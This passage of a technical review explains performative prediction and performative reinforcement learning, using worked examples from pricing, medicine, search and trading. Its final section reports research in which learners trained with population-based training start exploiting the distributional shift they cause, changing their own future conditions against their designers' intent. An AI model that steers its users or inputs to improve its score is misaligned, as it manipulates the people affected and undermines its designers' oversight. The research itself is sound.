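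If the policy chooses A a quarter of the time, A earns 0.45, B earns 0.55, and the average is 0.525, which is the highest possible. Because B earns more than A in the records, off-policy evaluation predicts that always choosing B would raise the average to 0.55. But when the policy always chooses B, B earns only 0.5. The response term is −0.05, and the average falls from 0.525 to 0.5. The new policy is also stable, since both actions now earn 0.5 and off-policy evaluation on the new records predicts no gain from switching back.

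Mandal and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly deploys a policy, records how the environment behaves, and finds the best policy for that environment to deploy next. They prove that this process converges to a stable policy if the environment responds gradually enough and the learner adds a strong enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty stops the policy from swinging from one extreme to another.

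The required penalty is enormous, however. Consider an environment with ten states where the learner values each period's reward at 90% of the previous period's, and where a one-unit change in the policy's behaviour changes the rewards by at most 0.01 units and the transition probabilities by at most 0.001. The theorem then requires a penalty coefficient above 265,000, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if each period's reward is at most 1. The learner would in effect ignore the rewards. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and retraining may well converge under much milder ones, but the theorem offers little assurance for a realistic system. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) also aims for a stable policy, and extends the approach to cases where an adversary has tampered with some of the records,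 as users can do with a chatbot that learns from them.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and measures each version's value in the environment that version produces. After many comparisons, it moves the policy in the direction that increased its value.

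If the policy in the two-action example chooses A 10% of the time, the records show an average reward of 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B, which suggests choosing A less. But the overall average reward is 0.509 when the policy is deployed with a 5% share of A and 0.521 with a 15% share. Comparing these deployments correctly suggests choosing A more, because it includes the effect that choosing A has on B's reward.

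Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm can get as close as desired to an optimal policy. The number of measurements it needs grows roughly with the fourth power of the required accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. This is efficient by the standards of the theory, and in their simulation the algorithm found better policies than retraining did. Outside simulation, each measurement requires deploying a policy and waiting for the environment to respond, which took about a year at the German petrol stations. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) take a related approach in *Performative Policy Gradient*, where they derive a formula for how changing a policy affects its value when the environment also responds, and build a learning algorithm on it.

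Both lines of work generally assume that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the environment. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this is hard to verify and can fail when other agents respond strategically, since a small policy change can make a rival's best response jump. Mandal therefore studies learners that draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Such a learner can always reach local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. Local stability means that no small adjustment looks like an improvement on average in the states the deployed policies visit. A very different policy might still do better by reaching other states. Ruling that out requires a limit on how much any policy can alter the transition probabilities. Even with that limit, Mandal proves that if the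 learner has data only from its deployed policies, in the worst case a gap remains that no amount of data can close.

To apply the results on stable policies, an evaluator would need a limit on how strongly the environment can respond, and new records after every deployment that cover all the relevant actions. The evaluator would then know that a policy suits the environment it produces, but not that it beats the policy it replaced. The results on optimal policies require measurements of many similar policies, each in the environment it produces, and a reason to believe that the response is smooth. Logs from a single policy provide none of this. In the two-action example, the records for a 10% share of A show rewards of 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. An environment where these rewards stayed the same whatever A's share would produce the same records, and in that environment always choosing B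 really would be best.

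## Performative prediction: a general theory of models that change their own data

The notions of stable and optimal policies come from a theory about predictions that addresses an old problem. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics could not forecast the economy, because people would act on any forecast that carried authority and so change the outcome. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount the answer Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Suppose a pollster publishes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and some voters react to the number. If a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, at least one possible forecast would come true if published. On a graph of the result against the forecast, both running from 0 to 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends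 on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may change both their features and their outcomes in response.

A model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map D takes θ and returns D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results when the model is in use. A loss function scores each prediction, with lower scores for better ones. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on its own data:

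PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

As with policies, a model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the deployed model produces, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a deployer can check stability, but not optimality, by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better.

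The survey also splits performative risk into the loss on logged data and the response term, shown in brackets. If φ is the model that was running when the records were made, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Because the response term now measures a loss, a negative value is good news. A firm can therefore reduce its performative risk by predicting current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. (How much steering a firm can do depends on its performative power.)

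### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with biased coins. Each coin has a visible mark, X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θX, so θ is the weight the model gives to the mark. The true probability is 0.5 + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is how much the mark matters by itself and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the toss. Video recommendations work a little like this, since a service prominently displays the videos it predicts a viewer will like, which makes a click more likely.

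Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and suppose the logs come from model 0, which always predicts 50%. With squared error as the loss, a short calculation gives

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 0.25 − 2(μ + εφ)θ + θ²

On the logs, φ is 0, and the loss is lowest at θ = μ = 0.2, the ordinary machine-learning solution. A model is stable if fitting a new model to the data it produces returns the same θ, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Setting φ equal to θ before minimizing the loss gives the optimal model, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

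| Effect of the forecast | Model | Loss on the logs | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | Ordinary, θ = 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| | Stable, θ = 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| | Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.183 |
| ε = −0.2 | Ordinary, θ = 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.226 |
| | Stable, θ = 0.167 | 0.211 | 0.222 |
| | Optimal, θ = 0.143 | 0.213 | 0.221 |

When ε is 0.2, evaluating the three models on the logs underestimates how well each would perform in use and reverses their ranking. Bolder forecasts score worse on the logs because they overstate the coins' current bias, but using them makes the coins more biased and therefore easier to predict.

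When ε is −0.2, each forecast makes itself less likely to come true, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts congestion there. The logs are then too favourable. Model 0 has a loss of 0.25 wherever it runs, so an analyst would expect the ordinary model to reduce the loss by 0.040, but the actual reduction is 0.024. The ranking from the logs is again the reverse of the true one. Both values of ε produce the same logs, because model 0 ignores the mark and so has no effect on the coins.

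Collecting new records from the stable model does not solve the problem. With ε = 0.2, the estimated loss on data from model 0.25 is 0.194 for model 0.333 and 0.188 for model 0.25, so an analyst would see no reason to switch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

### A limit on the error from using logs

Analysts can limit the size of this error if they know how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response with the earth mover's distance, W. Imagine each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance between two distributions is the least work it takes to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if this distance is never more than ε times the distance between the models' parameters:

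W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − φ‖

Now suppose that moving a data point by one unit changes model θ's loss by at most L. Reshaping the logged distribution into the new one then changes the average loss by at most L for each unit of work. Putting the two together gives a limit on the error of an evaluation from logs:

|PR(θ) − Risk(θ, D(φ))| ≤ L × W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ L × ε × ‖θ − φ‖

The error is therefore at most the product of the loss's sensitivity to the data, the distribution's sensitivity to the model, and the distance between the logged model and the new one. The same argument applies to the value of a policy if we replace the loss with the outcome and treat each data point as a person's situation and possible outcomes.

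In the coin example, changing one toss from heads to tails changes the loss of model θ by 2θ, so L = 2θ. The limit on the error is 0.016 for model 0.2 and 0.044 for model 0.333, and the actual errors equal these limits.

This is only an upper limit, so the error can be small even when the limit is high. Suppose deploying model 0.2 had no effect on any coin's bias but raised the share of coins marked +1 from 50% to 60%. The distribution would change, so the limit would be above zero. But the model predicts both kinds of coin equally well, so its loss would stay at 0.210 and the error would be zero.

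If two models' logged losses differ by more than the sum of their limits, the model with the lower logged loss must also have the lower loss in use. The logged losses of models 0.2 and 0.333 differ by 0.018, but their limits add up to 0.060, so an analyst who knew ε would not trust the ranking. If ε were 0.05, the limits would add up to only 0.015, and the ranking would have to be correct. Model 0.2 would then have a loss in use of 0.206, against 0.217 for model 0.333.

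An analyst can calculate L and the distance between the models without deploying anything, but must estimate ε from experiments, earlier deployments or knowledge of how people respond.

### When retraining settles down

Many organizations deal with changing data by regularly refitting their models. In the coin example with ε = 0.2, a model fitted to the data from model θ has the parameter 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, repeated retraining gives parameters of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, which quickly approach the stable value of 0.25.

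Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in the parameters with at least some strength γ.
- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The distribution map's sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

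Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. That changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, and because the loss curves with strength γ, the best-fitting model moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last. In the coin example, γ and β are both 2, so the gap to the stable model shrinks by a factor of five each round, as in the sequence.

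Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. For example, a model might have a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, a loss of *y* × θ, and an outcome *y* that always equals ε times the deployed θ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so it is not strongly convex. If the deployed θ is positive, *y* is also positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying this model makes *y* negative, so the next model has θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

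Perdomo and colleagues also show that, if the loss is strongly convex, the parameters of a stable model and an optimal one differ by at most 2Lε/γ. For coin models with θ between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.4 and the actual difference is 0.083. A small ε keeps the bound small, but it also means that the logs were not far wrong to begin with.

They also tested retraining on a simulated lender, using 18,357 real credit records with ten features each. Applicants could change three features: their use of existing credit, number of open credit lines and number of real-estate loans. They shifted each one in the direction that lowered their predicted risk, by ε times the weight that the lender's model gave it. This did not change whether they defaulted, so it is gaming of the kind that strategic classification describes. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge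 when it was large. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. Because the researchers chose how applicants respond, the simulation illustrates the theorem but is not evidence of how strongly real applicants react.

Many real decisions break the sensitivity condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cutoff, and the student's actual chance of graduating then jumps. No finite ε satisfies the condition at such a jump, and there may be no stable model. For example, suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Refitting to the latest data then produces predictions that alternate between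 0 and 1.

A stable model can be hard to find even where one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that the search is still tractable slightly beyond the retraining condition but soon becomes PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a class of problems, including finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the deployer choose at random among several models. They use no-regret algorithms, learning procedures whose average loss ends up about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove, without assuming anything about how people respond, that a random choice among all the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable. In the example with the cutoff at 0.5, refitting to all past data instead of only the latest gives the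 predictions 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach 1/2, here also the optimal prediction. But a stable mixture, like a stable policy, can be far from optimal.

### Medical predictions that fulfil or negate themselves

Performative risk measures how well a model predicts, and a model can predict better while the people it makes predictions about do worse. Medical risk models show this clearly because doctors act on them. Acting on a prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely (a self-fulfilling prediction) or less likely (a self-negating one). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a model that predicts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies, and how a model that predicts a return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that prevents it.

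van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It fits a model to past records, when everyone received the treatment, and finds that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. It therefore reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

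Hospitals often judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. The next table adds numbers to the radiotherapy example and to a second example, in which no one received a heart drug until a model identified high-risk patients. Each example has two groups of equal size.

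| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiotherapy: six-month survival** | | |
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| **Heart drug: heart attacks** | | |
| Low-risk patients | 10% | 10% |
| High-risk patients | 30% | 15% |
| All patients | 20% | 12.5% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.56 |

AUC rises for the harmful radiotherapy model and falls for the beneficial heart model, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the beneficial one.

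Retraining does not correct the radiotherapy model either. A refitted model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital continues to withhold treatment and the next records match the prediction, which makes the model performatively stable. Its performative risk, measured in squared error, is 0.20, lower than the original model's loss of 0.24 on the old records, because a death that is 80% likely is easier to predict than one that is 60% likely.

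Checking calibration reveals more. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The original radiotherapy model loses its calibration because it predicts 40% for a group in which only 20% now survive, but the heart model loses its calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records can stay calibrated in use only if it doesn't change any treatment that affects outcomes. Poor calibration after deployment may be a sign that the model has changed treatment, but it doesn't show whether patients benefited.

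These proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, and a single deployment. In numerical experiments in this setting, some models harmed patients while their AUC rose, even when treatment effects were of ordinary size. The researchers conclude that hospitals should judge a model by patients' outcomes instead of its predictive accuracy, ideally in a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers.

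A self-fulfilling model can also prevent hospitals from collecting the evidence that would show it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, who might include stem-cell transplant recipients. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records will not show it, because none of them receive the treatment. In off-policy evaluation terms, the data lack the coverage needed to evaluate a rule that would treat them.

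Self-negating models cause a different problem, because their success distorts the records used to train later models. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model's threshold to flag 90% of the patients who had the outcome, then measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it left unflagged. The specificity of a model that predicted deaths fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. A death-prediction model built after the hospital had started using a model for acute kidney injury had 8% to 15% lower specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

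Suppose, for example, that doctors prescribe the heart drug to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, and the drug lowers the high-risk group's recorded risk from 30% to 15%. A model fitted to these records no longer flags the group, so doctors stop prescribing and the risk returns to 30%. The next model flags the group again. An analyst who knows which patients received the drug can avoid this cycle by estimating what each patient's risk would be without it. Vaid and colleagues similarly conclude that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model, and that no method of updating seems to work in every case. The ranges they report are wide because their simulation covers different assumptions. In a real hospital, nobody knows in advance how closely clinicians will follow a model or how effective their response will be.

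### Changing people and learning from them

The more people a model affects, the less an organization may be able to learn from its records about everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off in *Performative Learning Theory*, for organizations that train a model on a sample of people and then use it on a whole population. For example, a navigation company might test new route predictions on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers' behavior confirms the predictions and other drivers' behavior contradicts them, so the company releases a model that was accurate in the test but fails elsewhere.

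The researchers derive limits on how much worse the model can do in the population than in the sample. One part of these limits comes from chance in who was sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A second part increases with the share of sampled people whose data change in response to the predictions, so a larger sample does not reduce it if that share stays the same. The second part also grows with each round of retraining, exponentially if people respond strongly enough.

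They illustrate the limits with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. If these changes were responses to a model's predictions of long-term unemployment, the model's loss in the population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.30, with 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and the response for 0.29. The loss is logarithmic, and a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, so a gap of 0.30 is large for a 3% response.

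A second illustration, with 41,585 people, simulated an employment agency that gives job training to those at highest risk. The simulation assumed that everyone who received training found work. The guarantee became weaker as the share of the sample that the agency trained rose from 1% to 50%.

Like the limit for logged evaluation, these limits describe worst cases. A weak guarantee does not show that the predictions are bad, and an agency that can help half of its clients should not help fewer just to reduce its effect on its own data. The limits are loose because Rodemann and colleagues assume little about how people respond beyond a bound on the sensitivity.

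They suggest using the first model, fitted before anyone responded, and using later samples to estimate how strongly people react. This gives the tightest guarantee, but not always the best model. In the coin example with ε = 0.2, the first fitted model has a loss of 0.194 in use, while the stable model that retraining approaches has a loss of 0.188.

### Responses that take time

The basic theory assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of when it runs or what ran before it. Perdomo and colleagues state this explicitly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, under this assumption, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The assumption fails for the robot with worn motors and for the German petrol stations, where margins took about a year to rise.

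*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new distribution depend on the previous distribution as well as the current model. In one example, some groups learn about a new model later than others and keep responding to old ones. In another, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its final response in each round.

Slow adjustment can mislead even an organization that tests the new model in use. Suppose the coins in the example with ε = 0.2 complete 10% of their remaining adjustment each month. After one month, model 0.2 has a loss of 0.208 and model 0.333 has a loss of 0.223, much as one would expect from the logs. Model 0.333 does not have the lower loss until the tenth month. A six-month trial would therefore lead to the wrong choice, even if it covered every coin.

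Memory can also prevent retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the model predicts a single number, and each new outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the prediction. If the outcome depended only on the prediction, retraining would converge for any ε below 1. With memory, it converges only if ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.6, a one-unit change in the prediction moves the outcome by 0.6 in the first round. That change carries over into later rounds, so if the deployer kept the same prediction, the total effect would grow to 1.5. Each round of retraining then makes a change 1.2 times as large as the one before. Their general condition for convergence is ε < 1/(1 + β/γ), which is always stricter than the original γ/β.

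If the condition holds, retraining converges to a stable pair of a model and a distribution, where the distribution stays the same as long as that model is in use. Brown and colleagues also study an approach in which the deployer waits until the data have nearly settled before retraining. When some groups respond late, this takes about as many rounds in total but fewer refits. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) uses the same framework but aims for the optimal model instead of a stable one.

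Other researchers have relaxed the assumption. According to Brown and colleagues, Li and Wai let each new sample depend on the previous one, and Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese let the distribution map itself change over time. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on random mixtures to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. They also cover the case where several organizations deploy models at once and affect each other's data. A bank that does not change its credit model may then see different applicants after a rival bank changes its own.

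## Why the shift may grow with a policy's capability and reach

Suppose 1,000 people drive to work each morning on one of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus 0.04 minutes for every car on it, and road B takes 20 minutes plus 0.02 minutes per car. The logs show 700 cars on A, which takes 38 minutes, and 300 on B, which takes 26. If a new route app moves one driver from A to B, that driver saves about 12 minutes, as an analyst would predict from the logs.

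If the app moves 200 drivers, each road carries 500 cars and takes 30 minutes, so the drivers who moved save 8 minutes instead of 12. If it moves 400, road A takes 22 minutes and road B, where the app sent them, takes 34. Those drivers still save 4 minutes compared with their old journey, but any one of them would save another 12 by staying on road A.

| Drivers moved to B | Road A | Road B | Average journey, forecast from the logs | Average journey, actual |
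|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 26 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| 200 | 30 | 30 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| 400 | 22 | 34 | 29.6 | 30.4 |

Based on the logs, moving 400 drivers looks better than moving 200, but moving 200 gives a shorter average journey. The response term also changes sign. Moving 200 drivers shortens the average journey by more than forecast, because the 500 who remain on A have less traffic. Moving 400 adds enough traffic to B to outweigh this benefit.

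Drivers who follow the same rule can use different apps. If 40 companies have ten users each, every company can correctly predict that moving only its own users would save them 11.8 minutes. But if all 40 act on that prediction, they move 400 drivers.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure how much one firm can change the people it deals with. A firm's performative power is the largest average change that it can cause in its participants' data by changing its algorithm:

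P = max over actions *f* of (1/*n*) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here *n* is the number of participants, z(u) is participant *u*'s present data, and z_f(u) is what those data would become if the firm took action *f*. The analyst chooses whose data to look at and how to measure distance. For a video platform, the participants could be creators who change their videos to suit the ranking, or viewers who spend more time on a certain kind of video. For the route app, the data are the road each driver takes, and a change of road counts as a distance of 1. An app with 400 users who are all on road A and always follow its directions has a power of 0.4, while an app with one such user has a power of 0.001.

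A firm's power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering people in addition to learning from them. Hardt and colleagues compare the model that fits the firm's existing data best with the model that does best on the data its own use produces. They prove that the second model's loss in use is lower by at most 4LP, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The reasoning resembles that behind the error bound for logs. Each model's data lie within P of the present data, so any two models' data lie within 2P of each other. The logs therefore misstate each model's loss by at most 2LP, and a comparison of two models can be wrong by at most 4LP.

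A firm with little power can therefore rely on its existing data, but a firm with a lot of power does not necessarily gain from using that power. In the coin example with ε = 0.2, suppose the forecaster can choose any θ from 0 to 0.333 and currently uses 0. Its power is then 0.067 and L is 0.667, so the gain from steering can be at most 0.178. The actual gain is 0.011.

### Monopoly, personal rules and competition

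Hardt and colleagues use strategic classification to study where a firm's power comes from. In the earlier lending example, nobody raises their credit score by more than 20 points, because a loan is worth £1,000 and each point costs £50. With a single cutoff, a fifth of the applicants are close enough to reach it, and they raise their scores by 10 points on average. The lender's power is therefore 2 points per applicant.

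Personalisation increases this power. If a lender could set a separate cutoff for each applicant, 20 points above their present score, almost all of them would raise their scores by the full 20 points. The lender's power would be 18 points per applicant rather than 20, because those near the top of the scale have less room to rise. Outside options reduce the lender's power. If applicants can get a loan worth £600 elsewhere without any effort, this lender's loan is worth only £400 more to them, so they will raise their scores by at most 8 points, and the power of a single cutoff falls to 0.32.

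Competition can remove a firm's power to change its applicants. Suppose two identical lenders compete, and applicants go to the one with the lower cutoff. Each undercuts the other until both reach a cutoff of 66.7, where the profit on good loans just covers the losses on defaults. If one lender then raises its cutoff, applicants go to the other and nobody's score changes. If it lowers its cutoff, it loses money. So neither lender can change the applicants without losing money. Hardt and colleagues prove this result for two firms that offer the same service and judge people by a single score.

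Yet 200 applicants still raise their scores to 66.7. Records from before either lender used a cutoff would mislead both lenders, although each has a performative power of zero. Performative power describes what one firm can do while its rivals keep their policies unchanged, so an evaluator also needs to know how many other firms are about to make the same change.

In the coin example, suppose each coin responds to one forecaster chosen at random from several. With ε = 0.2, a single forecaster would choose the optimal model, 0.333. Two competing forecasters would each settle on 0.286, and ten would each settle on 0.256, close to the stable model at 0.25. With more competitors, each forecaster has less influence over the coins and so less reason to make them predictable. But if all ten adopt a new model together, the coins change exactly as much as they would if a single forecaster adopted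 it. In Hardt and colleagues' analysis, firms that collude likewise regain a monopolist's power.

### A measurement on search pages

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used performative power to examine the central question in that case, how far a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging a page. They had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that changed the page after it arrived. For each search, the extension randomly left the results alone, swapped two of them, or hid the ads and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and test users did not seem to notice it.

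The experiment recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 people over five months. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, the share of searches in which people clicked it fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, the box, the ads and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66%, although these pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

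Whichever result the extension put first usually got the most clicks. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would therefore find support for several different rankings, as with a performatively stable model. Google's first choice still got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there, which suggests that Google's own order was better.

These figures are a lower bound on Google's power, since the extension tried only a few mild changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical. To add up the effects across searches, they have to assume that a change to one search does not affect behaviour in later ones. That is plausible for occasional swaps that nobody notices, but after a permanent change, users might learn to scroll further, and websites might rewrite their pages or buy ads.

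Reach affects how strongly those websites would react. If a search engine handles 90% of searches, a site that it drops from first place to second loses about 40% of all its search clicks. If the engine handles only 5%, the site loses about 2%, and its owner may not bother to respond.

### Better policies and stronger reactions

Capability, meaning how well a policy finds and carries out actions that achieve its objective, could increase the response in several ways. Most simply, a better policy usually acts less like the one that produced the logs, because any improvement has to come from decisions it makes differently. The bound on the error of estimates made from logs grows with the distance between the two policies. But this distance is a poor measure of capability, because a random policy would also be far from the logging policy, and a very capable one might change only the one decision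 in fifty where a change helps most.

A more capable policy may also give other people more reason to react. Suppose a shop's pricing software costs a rival £2,000 a month in lost profit, and the rival could stop the loss by spending £5,000 a month on software of its own. The rival does nothing, because the software would cost more than it saved. If a better version of the shop's software costs the rival £20,000 a month, the rival buys its own. Experience with the weaker version would be a bad guide to the effects of the better one, because the weaker version provoked no reaction. This argument applies only if the policy succeeds at other people's expense. Software that succeeded by cutting the shop's waste would give the rival much less reason to react.

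### Wider adoption and the returns to reading the news

Capable policies also tend to spread, so a more capable policy often has more reach. This can matter in trading, where someone who spots a mispriced share profits only until others spot it too. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $110, but the price at first rises only to $106 because many traders are slow to understand the news. A trader who uses a language model to interpret the news at once can buy at $106 and gain $4. If so many slow traders start using the same model that the price jumps straight to $109, the gain falls to $1, but a backtest on the old prices would still show $4.

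*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) models this process formally. In the model, prices are a weighted average of traders' assessments, so using a language model is profitable only if its assessment of the news is better than the one already reflected in the price, and wide adoption removes that advantage. The paper also tests a strategy on headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4 judged whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price. For news that came out while the market was closed, the strategy bought the shares with good news at the opening price, bet against those with bad news, and closed its positions at the end of the day. It gained 0.34% a day on average before trading costs.

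The strategy's Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the return varies, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that the spread of language models has made prices more accurate, but acknowledge that changing market conditions could have contributed.

The timing fits that explanation only in part. More than half of the total fall came between late 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that GPT-3.5 was available from March 2022 and that another study found a sharp rise in fund managers' use of generative AI that year. But nobody could trade on GPT-4's judgments in 2022. The Sharpe ratios are also noisy, with a standard error of about 1 when estimated from a year of daily returns and about 2 from a single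 quarter, so the drop from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance.

Researchers later found little profit left to earn, at least from large companies' shares. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested models that read news about companies in the S&P 500 index between January and July 2026. They removed company names from the news and fixed their analysis plan before looking at the results. Three commercial models' readings had a daily correlation of 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight change in price, but almost none with the change after the market opened, when a trader could have acted. A model the researchers had trained themselves looked better at first, but its correlation with the whole day's change fell from 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.020 in the final test. None of the planned strategies was profitable once the researchers allowed for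 trading costs and the number of strategies they had tried. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that five AI trading agents also favoured shares with good news, although good news had almost no correlation with returns over the next five days.

One would expect these results if adoption had eroded the profits, but they do not test that explanation. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that share prices of the largest companies did not keep falling after bad news even in their earlier data, and that GPT-4 predicted later returns much better for small companies. Their strategy still made money before trading costs when they left out the smallest and cheapest shares, but news about S&P 500 companies may never have offered much profit after the market opened. Dehkordi and colleagues also designed their test to remove errors that make backtests look too good, such as trying many strategies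 and reporting the best. Removing those errors would lower the measured returns even if no other trader had changed anything.

### Policies that gain by changing people

So far the response has been a side effect, but a policy can also do better because of the shift it causes. Suppose a news service scores its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The service might want better predictions of what readers like, but the score also rises if unpredictable readers leave. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. They asked when a learning algorithm will start to exploit such a shift, even though its designers did not intend it to.

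One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The designers want the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to improve its future conditions. In a second test, a learner predicts two numbers, and a bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict later.

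Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to sacrifice current performance to improve their later conditions. Each learner's objective was unchanged, but the learners that happened to improve their own conditions scored better later, so the method copied them. Q-learning, another common algorithm, also failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs, even without population-based training.

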